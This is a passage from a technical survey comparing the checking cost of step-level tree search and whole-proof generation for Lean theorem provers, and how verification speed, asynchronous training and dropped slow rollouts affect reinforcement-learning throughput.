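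BFS-Prover and the distilled Kimina model are the same size and have the same score, but BFS-Prover's budget allows 2,400 times as many calls. The difference in checking time is much smaller. At 45 milliseconds per tactic, the average from Shen and Shi's tests, 2.5 million tactics take about 31 core-hours. The 1,024 whole proofs take about one hour at the 3.8 seconds per proof in AXLE's benchmark, or 22 hours at the 77 seconds that Milikic and colleagues measured for three public provers. The tactics therefore take between 1.4 and 28 times as long to check as the whole proofs, depending almost entirely on how long each whole proof takes.

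These are upper limits, because a prover can stop as soon as it finds a proof. The test problems also differed slightly because the Kimina team corrected eight miniF2F problems that had no solution, which could raise a score by as much as 3.3 points.

*Kimina-Prover Preview* plots scores against the number of queries to the model, and tree search looks very inefficient on that chart. A query for one tactic isn't comparable to a query for a long answer, but generating whole proofs is probably still more efficient when measured in tokens. At 30 tokens per tactic, BFS-Prover's budget is about 74 million tokens. The Kimina model's is at most 33 million, which assumes that every answer fills its 32,000-token context.

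Even when a single benchmark study tests both kinds of prover, their budgets can count different things. *FormalML* (2025), for example, allows a budget of up to 8 × 50 for best-first search and up to 32 attempts for whole-proof generation.

### Comparisons that hold the model or the budget fixed

*Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) has the cleanest test of search itself. It used one 7-billion-parameter model, gave every strategy 256 tactics per theorem, and tested on 458 theorems whose reference proofs have two to five steps. In the "independent attempts" column below, the model also writes one tactic at a time and sees each proof state, but it starts over after an error. Comparing search with that column therefore isolates the value of returning to earlier states, but the column doesn't measure whole-proof generation.

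| Training | Independent attempts | Best-first search | Depth-first search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 23.8% | 19.2% | 20.3% |
| Adjusted to the search strategy | 26.6% | 25.1% | 20.7% | 22.5% |
| Adjusted to the budget only | 25.1% | 26.9% | 23.6% | 25.1% |

With ordinary training, best-first search proved about 12 more theorems than independent attempts, but the other two searches shown proved fewer. The adjusted training gives less weight to steps that the model will probably find anyway in several tries. With the best training for each, best-first search proved about one more theorem than independent attempts, and the choice of training mattered more than the choice of search.

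In theory, search should have done much better, for the same reason that keeping closed goals helps. If a proof has five steps and the model finds each one with probability 0.3, independent attempts totalling 256 tactics have about a 35% chance of finding a proof. A search that kept each correct step would need only about 17 tactics on average. But in a real search, it isn't known which steps are correct. Ousherovitch and Tewari point out that a valid but useless tactic can lead the search into a branch that uses up much of the budget.

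The test may also understate what search can do, because proofs of two to five steps have little shared work to save. Each strategy also had at most 90 seconds per theorem, which may have favoured independent attempts because they generated 16 tactics at a time, while best-first search generated four.

Acharya and colleagues compared stepwise and whole-proof search more directly, using the same model for both. Their COPRA-style agent could write up to 30 single tactics, and their Reflexion-style agent could write up to 30 whole proofs. The stepwise agent solved four more problems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven more with GPT-6 Luna, but used about three times as many Lean calls (see the earlier table).

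| | Stepwise, Haiku | Whole proofs, Haiku | Stepwise, Luna | Whole proofs, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3,285 | 1,340 | 4,893 | 1,716 |
| Output tokens | 3.80 million | 4.33 million | 6.27 million | 5.23 million |
| Time per theorem in the search phase | 359 s | 285 s | 791 s | 570 s |

The stepwise agent solved slightly more problems. The two agents wrote similar numbers of tokens, but the stepwise agent took 26% longer with Haiku and 39% longer with Luna. Some of that extra time probably comes from cold starts, so the experiment doesn't settle how the two agents compare on time.

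Reaper-1 is almost the same size as the whole-proof model Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B. It solved 79.9% of miniF2F with 32 searches per problem, compared with 76.6% for Kimina-Prover with 32 proofs. These budgets are not equal, because each of Reaper-1's searches can run 8,192 simulations. Its full test took about three hours on 32 GPUs and 800 processor cores, or about 10 core-hours per problem. At 26 seconds per proof, the average in the EPFL training run, 10 core-hours would be enough to check roughly 1,360 whole proofs instead of 32.

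Making 1,360 attempts per problem might well close the gap. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B model starts from a similar score, 75.6%, and gains 6.4 points between 32 and 8,192 attempts, about twice Reaper-1's lead. The GPUs could become the limit, though, because if each answer had 10,000 tokens, every GPU would have to generate about 9,600 tokens per second to finish in the same three hours. Reaper-1 also has help from a separate 8-billion-parameter model that picks useful library facts, though it takes less than 9% of the inference time.

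*LEVER* (2026) compares a search over a graph of subgoals with an agent that keeps the whole proof in one conversation. Both use the same model at the same prices, with a budget of $3 per problem. The search solved more problems at almost every budget from $0.25 upwards. It can include attempts to prove any subgoal directly, so the result is stronger evidence for splitting theorems into parts than for searching over single tactics.

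### When one attempt contains a whole search

Splitting a theorem into intermediate claims helps both step-level and whole-proof search. In BFS-Prover-V2, a general-purpose model can act as a planner and propose these claims. All the search processes then work on the same claim until one proves it. The planner raised the 32B model's miniF2F score from 86.1% to 95.1%. *Hilbert* applies the same idea to a whole-proof model, making four attempts at each subgoal before splitting it further. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B model, writing proofs without prior reasoning, solved 75.0% of miniF2F in 8,192 direct attempts. It helped solve 98.4% as part of *Hilbert*, with Gemini 2.5 Pro splitting the theorems.

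For such systems, the number of attempts is no longer a good measure of how much checking they do. Ganguly and colleagues collected the PutnamBench results in the table.

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | 184 | 13.0% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover (2026) | 118 | 41.5% |
| *Hilbert* (2025) | 1,840 | 70.0% |
| Goedel-Architect (2026) | 4 | 88.8% |
| EasyProver (2026) | 1 | 99.6% |

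A single EasyProver attempt can involve hundreds of agents, each calling Lean many times, so it may use far more checking than 184 attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2.

Some evaluations measure agents by time or tokens instead. *MathAdv* gave Harmonic's hosted prover Aristotle one attempt of up to 30 minutes per problem, but could not measure how much computation it used internally. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* reports PutnamBench results by tokens per attempt, with eight attempts at each problem. The model solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million. A token budget measures the model's work well, but Lean time also depends on how often the agent checks its file and how much of the file Lean reprocesses.

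If the agent adds five tactics at a time to a 100-tactic proof and checks the whole file after each addition, Lean runs 5 + 10 + … + 100 = 1,050 tactics, even if every addition is correct. At 0.05 seconds each, that is about 53 seconds, ten times as long as checking the finished proof once. The first formula therefore underestimates the checking for such an agent unless the server can reuse the unchanged beginning of the file.

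### Why many provers moved to whole proofs

In 2024 and early 2025, step-level provers held several of the best published miniF2F scores, but whole-proof models such as Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 soon overtook them. One explanation is that checking step-level search had come to take too much compute. *Kimina-Prover Preview* argues that explicit search adds overhead and complexity that limit how far it can scale, and slides from a 2025 talk on the model at the mathematics institute ICERM call such search "computationally expensive and complex".

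The Kimina report's figures only partly support this explanation. The report contrasts the 640 processor cores Kimina used for checking with the thousands that earlier systems used. But one of the two earlier systems it cites, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, also generates whole proofs, so step-level search can't be the only reason for the higher numbers. The report attributes Kimina's modest need for processors to the model's long answers, which slowed proof generation and gave Lean plenty of time to keep up.

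By a rough calculation, step-level checking doesn't clearly take more CPU time than whole-proof checking for the same number of generated tokens. Each training iteration produced 8,000 answers, and late in training an answer averaged about 10,000 tokens, or 80 million tokens in total. Checking 8,000 whole proofs at 3.8 to 26 seconds each takes between 8 and 58 core-hours. If a step-level prover used the same 80 million tokens to write 30-token tactics, it would produce about 2.7 million of them, and checking them at 45 milliseconds each would take 33 core-hours.

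#### Long reasoning before the proof

The evidence for long reasoning is stronger. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) compares two modes of the same prover, one that writes the proof directly and one that reasons first. The 7B model solves 75.0% of miniF2F with 8,192 direct attempts. With reasoning, it solves 75.6% with 32 attempts and 82.0% with 8,192. Reasoning therefore replaces thousands of checks on a hard problem, but it makes the answers longer.

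The order of events is also consistent with this explanation. Before models used long reasoning, whole-proof models did worse than step-level ones, even with very large budgets. The whole-proof models DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 60.2% and 64.7%, while the step-level BFS-Prover solved 70.8%. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), errors accumulate in whole-proof generation because the model has no access to the intermediate proof states. Reasoning gives the model a chance to find some of those errors itself. Kimina-Prover drafts pieces of Lean code while it reasons, and its training requires these drafts to cover at least 60% of the final proof. Much of the trial and error that a search would do in Lean then happens in the model's text, which moves the work from CPUs to GPUs.

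Long reasoning takes fewer tokens when one plan serves an entire proof, though step-level search can use it too, as *Aristotle* does before it chooses its next tactics. For a proof of 20 tactics, 10,000 tokens of reasoning come to 500 per tactic. In the first example, a search that used 500 tokens on each of its 1,500 tactics would use 750,000, more than twice as many as the 32 whole proofs.

BFS-Prover-V2 is the main reason for caution. Its 7B version writes tactics directly from the proof state and solved 82.4%, about the same as DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B model with reasoning. Reaching that result took about 10 million tree searches per training round, on a collection of 3 million problems.

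#### Simpler training

Whole-proof training can reuse methods developed for ordinary mathematics problems, because each answer gets a single reward. The Kimina team, for example, adapted an existing reinforcement-learning system. Step-level training usually alternates between searching for proofs and training on the steps of the successful ones. It also needs a search program that works reliably with live proof states.

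The difference in training effort is real but easy to exaggerate. BFS-Prover-V2 stopped improving several times, and its developers responded by filtering out tactics that were too easy or too surprising for the model and periodically retraining from an earlier model. Whole-proof training had difficulties too. The Kimina team had to filter answers by format and discard half of the negative examples at random to keep the model from losing its answer format. Step-level training also doesn't have to be a large project, since Reaper-1's reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days.

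Training can also blur the distinction between the two designs. Over the course of training, Reaper-1's proofs needed fewer separate steps, but each step contained more tactics and calls to automatic solvers, so in the second formula *N* falls while *t* rises. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend considering the number of steps and the execution time together. A search whose steps each contain half a proof uses its checking budget much as whole-proof generation does.

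#### Better use of accelerators

Independent whole proofs are easy to generate in large batches, and the GPUs can finish a batch without waiting for Lean. A step-level search alternates between generating tactics on the GPUs and running them in Lean. In another of Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiments, Lean ran one tactic at a time for each theorem, and every model had limited GPU time for evaluation. The tests covered all 458 theorems with 16 or 64 tactics per theorem, but with 1,024, only 56 or 57 theorems were finished for both of the models being compared.

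This is partly a limitation of their set-up, since many searches can share the same GPUs, with some using them while others wait. BFS-Prover ran 96 search processes alongside eight GPUs on each machine, and Reaper-1's test used 25 processor cores per GPU. These ratios show that step-level systems can be built without enormous numbers of processors, but they don't show how busy the GPUs were. Testing the explanation properly would require running both kinds of prover on the same machines and recording how long the GPUs are idle.

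## When faster checking shortens training

Faster checking shortens training only if another part of the process is waiting for the results. This is the case in synchronous training, where the training program can't update the model or start the next batch until the checker has scored every attempt the model generated in the current one. In the EPFL training run on Lean proofs, generation and updates took about 630 seconds of each 1,050-second step, and checking took the other 420.

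If checking takes a share *p* of a step, removing it entirely makes the step faster by a factor of at most

1/(1 − *p*).

At 40%, this ceiling is 1.67. If checks become *f* times faster, the speedup factor is 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*f*). Checks twice as fast would make the EPFL step 1.25 times faster, and checks ten times as fast would make it 1.56 times faster. The hybrid rewards reached a speedup factor of 1.46.

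Most published shares are smaller. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed the synchronous training of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code.

| Workload | Checking's share of a step | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs, Milikic and colleagues | 40% | 1.67 |
| Code run against tests, Gao and colleagues | 13% | 1.15 |
| The same, after faster generation | nearly 22% | 1.28 |
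| Mathematics answers checked by simple rules, Gao and colleagues | 5% | 1.05 |

In the third row, the tests took up a larger share of the remaining time after Gao and colleagues made generation faster. A team that speeds up its GPU work may then find that checking has become worth improving.

### More processors

In the worker test by Milikic and colleagues, throughput rose by 15% from 32 workers to 64 and by less than 1% from 64 to 96. If checking scales the same way during training, checking a batch would take about 483 seconds with 32 workers. Doubling the workers to 64 would shorten the whole step by only about 6%, and adding another 32 would save about four seconds.

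Other projects use far more processors. Kimina-Prover used 640 cores and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used thousands, though the DeepSeek figure is for parallel tree search and may not apply to training.

In the EPFL test, the 96 workers probably competed for the cores and memory of one machine, so 640 cores spread across separate machines could still shorten checking. The EPFL batch contained at most 420 × 64 = 26,880 worker-seconds of checking, or 42 seconds for each of 640 workers. Since no check could run for more than 60 seconds, the batch would take at most 102 seconds by the bound from the first section. The whole step would then take at most 732 seconds, about as long as with hybrid rewards, and every verdict would be exact.

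A smaller expansion may be better value. Extra hardware pays for itself if it speeds up training by a larger factor than it raises the hourly price. Yan and colleagues used list prices of about $161 an hour for eight B200 GPUs and $4.75 for a machine with 96 virtual processors, which usually means 48 cores. Adding four such machines would provide 192 cores for $19 an hour, raising the hourly price by about 12%. By the same calculation as before, they would make the EPFL step at least 1.26 times faster. The real saving is smaller, because Lean workers usually need more memory than these machines have and the EPFL team's H100 GPUs are older and probably cheaper than B200s.

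### Scoring each attempt as it finishes

The checker can score each attempt as soon as the model finishes writing it, while the GPUs are still generating the rest of the batch. The model still updates only after the checker has scored every attempt, so training remains synchronous.

To see how much this could save, suppose that generation takes 500 of the EPFL run's 630 seconds and that attempts finish evenly between the 100th second and the 500th. Lean would start about 400 seconds earlier and finish 20 to 80 seconds after the last attempt. The step would fall from 1,050 seconds to at most 710 without faster checks or extra processors.

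Real batches may benefit even more from this approach, because most attempts finish long before the slowest. In Gao and colleagues' workloads, three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000. Several training systems now score attempts this way, including ROLL Flash, which *Part II* (2025) describes.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports how much longer training steps take when a language model judges the answers. A step took 313 seconds with simple rule-based rewards. The judge added 80% to this when it ran after generation and 44% when the two overlapped. A faster judge, also overlapped with generation, added 8%. The judge's speed mattered even with overlap because too much judging remained when generation ended.

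RollPacker combines overlapping with a time limit that adapts to each test case. The limit is

min(max(2 s, 1.5 × *T*), 30 s),

where *T* is the longest time that a correct program has taken on that test so far. If the slowest correct program took 4 seconds, the limit is 6. Before this change, about 5% of the prompts reached the fixed 30-second limit and delayed the whole reward stage.

RollPacker's changes to scoring made training 1.55 times faster for a 7-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, but only 1.12 times faster for a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 32,000. Checking takes up a smaller share of each training step when answers are longer. Part of the gain also comes from letting the judge model share GPUs with the model being trained, so these figures overstate the benefit of faster tests.

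Such a tight time limit would be riskier for Lean. A contest problem usually has a known efficient solution, but two correct proofs of the same theorem can take very different times to check. More than half of the EPFL proof attempts that timed out but later got a verdict were valid.

### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training removes the wait at the end of each batch. The model keeps generating, and the learner, which updates the model, uses whichever groups of attempts already have their rewards. A slow check delays one group while the learner works on others.

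Training then goes only as fast as the slower of two steps, producing scored groups and learning from them. If learning is slower, faster checks don't shorten training. If producing groups is slower, faster checks can shorten it, because each rollout occupies one of a limited number of places until its check finishes. With *N* places and an average of *T* seconds per rollout, including the check, the system completes *N*/*T* rollouts per second. Cutting *T* by 4% raises this rate about as much as adding 4% more places, provided the GPUs can handle them.

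Generation and updates usually need separate GPUs because they run at the same time. The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared GPUs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) argues that smaller teams may not be able to afford two pools of GPUs. Its system alternates between generation and updates on the same GPUs without waiting for the slowest rollout, and trains about twice as fast as a synchronous version.

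### Learning from an older model's attempts

With asynchronous training, some attempts come from an older version of the model, but the usual training methods assume that the current model produced them. After several updates, the model may no longer make the penalised mistakes, or may have become much less likely to use the successful steps.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) measures this lag, or staleness, as the number of updates the learner makes while an attempt is being generated, plus the number it makes while the finished attempt waits in a queue. Waiting for a verdict also adds to the lag. In one of Amazon's experiments, the learner made an update about every 161 seconds, and tests could run for up to 1,800 seconds. An attempt whose tests ran that long would fall about 11 updates behind during grading alone.

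A common safeguard is to discard attempts that are too old. Another is to limit the influence of tokens whose probability under the current model differs a lot from their probability when they were generated. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large model trained asynchronously with such a limit.

Gao and colleagues argue that asynchronous training often reduces accuracy, so they kept RollPacker synchronous. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that, on six mathematics benchmarks, filtering out stale data improved learning compared with unfiltered asynchronous training and kept the time advantage. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how much lag a system allows, so steps per hour alone is a poor measure of progress.

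### How much time checking takes in LEGO-RL

*LEGO-RL* reports timings for 3,699 training rollouts in which coding agents worked on software projects. The table omits some minor stages.

| Stage | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Share of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox set-up | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
| Agent at work | 841 s | 708 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Verification | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
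| Whole rollout | 920 s | 770 s | 3,189 s | 100% |

Removing verification would make the average rollout only 1.04 times faster, but one check in a hundred takes more than 15 minutes. A LEGO-RL training step has roughly 500 rollouts, so about five would include a check that long. In synchronous training, any of these checks could delay the whole batch if its agent also finished late, but after a short rollout, even a 15-minute check might end before the slowest agents finished.

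LEGO-RL also compares the two schedules directly. In 7.5 hours, synchronous training completed three steps and asynchronous training completed seven. The synchronous run used slower GPUs for updates. After correction for this, a synchronous step took an estimated 1.9 hours, compared with 1.0 for an asynchronous step. The asynchronous run allowed a lag of only one update.

Most of this gain comes from no longer waiting for the slowest agents, which account for most of the time. Even with asynchronous training, the learner spent 41% of its time waiting for rollouts from one agent program and 66% waiting for those from another, and faster verification would do little to shorten these waits.

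### Amazon's paired training runs

Yan and colleagues tested whether quicker access to sandboxes speeds up asynchronous training. The two runs in each pair trained at the same time on the same cluster but used different grading methods. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Pairs | Steps per run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewarmed grading sandboxes, compared with creation on demand | 3 | 25 | −8.7 s per step (−38.4 to +21.0) |
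| Reused grading sandboxes, compared with single-use warm ones | 3 | 40 | +3.0 s per step (−15.5 to +21.6) |
| Combined grading changes, compared with the original system | 6 | 150 | −2.3 points on held-out tasks (−4.2 to −0.4) |

Prewarming removed nearly all of the six-second wait for a grading sandbox, and the prewarmed runs reached step 24 in 9.4% less time. In two of the three pairs, however, most of the difference came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the removed waits could explain. From step 2 onwards, the difference was small and uncertain. The learner's work also happened to take about 20 seconds less per step in the prewarmed runs, which has no direct connection with sandboxes.

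The experiment therefore did not establish a lasting speedup, but it was too small to rule one out. With three pairs, it could reliably detect only a change of about 39 seconds, or 24% of a step. A realistic gain would be much smaller. Yan and colleagues traced the learner's waits and found that getting a grading sandbox accounted for 6% of step time when sandboxes were created on demand and 2% when they were prewarmed. That difference is about six seconds of a 161-second step. If results varied as much between pairs as they did here, a team would need roughly 30 pairs to detect a gain that size.

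Prewarming also can't help when the learner already has enough data. In the on-demand runs, the learner didn't have to wait in 41% of steps, and generation was paused for a quarter of the time because the queue of finished work was full.

The same traces suggest that running the tests is a better target for optimization than creating sandboxes. Tests took 8–11% of step time when each attempt ran one test suite, and 38% in production runs with up to two suites per attempt. Getting a sandbox for the agent never took more than 0.9%. Yan and colleagues warn that these shares don't predict speedups, because removing one delay can expose another.

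The six longer pairs, whose analysis the team fixed in advance, combined three changes: screening the training tasks, reusing warm sandboxes for grading, and requiring authentication. The warm pool had room for only 32 sandboxes and added new ones slowly. About half of the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds, so the mean wait rose from 7.2 seconds without the pool to 20.3 with it.

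The new system's models solved 46.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 48.4% for those from the original system. They did worse in five pairs and tied in one. The screening had also removed three training tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the longer waits, the different tasks or something else lowered the score.

### Dropping or postponing slow rollouts

A training program can also start more rollouts than it needs, keep the first ones to finish and cancel the rest. This shortens the wait in every batch, but the cancelled rollouts aren't a random sample. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a hard theorem and the program keeps the first eight. If the only two correct attempts have the longest reasoning, the eight it keeps are all wrong, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a theorem it can prove. If the program waits for verdicts before it counts an attempt as finished,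 it also drops correct proofs that are slow to check.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for terminal tasks, describes one step in which the program cancelled 48 of 561 rollouts. The counter of completed batches did not show the loss, because the batch was full. Shuffling the tasks doesn't remove the bias against slow ones, since they still finish last wherever they start.

*TAILROLL* (2026) limits the damage by stopping a slow rollout only after three others in its group have finished and leaving the partial result out of training. The reward did not fall in tests of this rule, but the rule removed at most 0.015% of the generated tokens in replays of recorded workloads with short steps.

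Postponing slow prompts loses less work than discarding them. RollPacker starts 25% more prompts than it needs and puts the unfinished ones in a queue. When the queue is full, it runs them together in a separate step and waits for all of them to finish. This made training 1.3 to 2.2 times faster, depending on the model, with nearly the same accuracy.

This changes only the order of the prompts, since every prompt is eventually used. Gao and colleagues say the same of the training data as a whole. But in the fast steps, RollPacker also generates 25% more answers per prompt than it needs and discards the slowest, so the model still trains on too few long answers.

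The program can instead save an unfinished rollout and continue it in a later step, a method that *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) attributes to a system called APRIL. This keeps the work already done, but the finished rollout contains text from several versions of the model.

Asynchronous systems can favour fast rollouts even if they don't cancel slow ones. Short rollouts finish first at the start of training, so the first updates would use almost nothing else. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update and then filling each batch with a range of lengths. *VenusRL* (2026) gives priority to rollouts that should finish soon, but moves a long one to the front of the queue before it becomes too old to use.

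Time limits bring back the same bias. *LEGO-RL* excludes rollouts that end in a timeout or a set-up failure. This removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent program, and timeouts were the main cause for the program with the highest rate. *T1* recommends recording the task types and lengths of dropped rollouts alongside the usual measures of speed.
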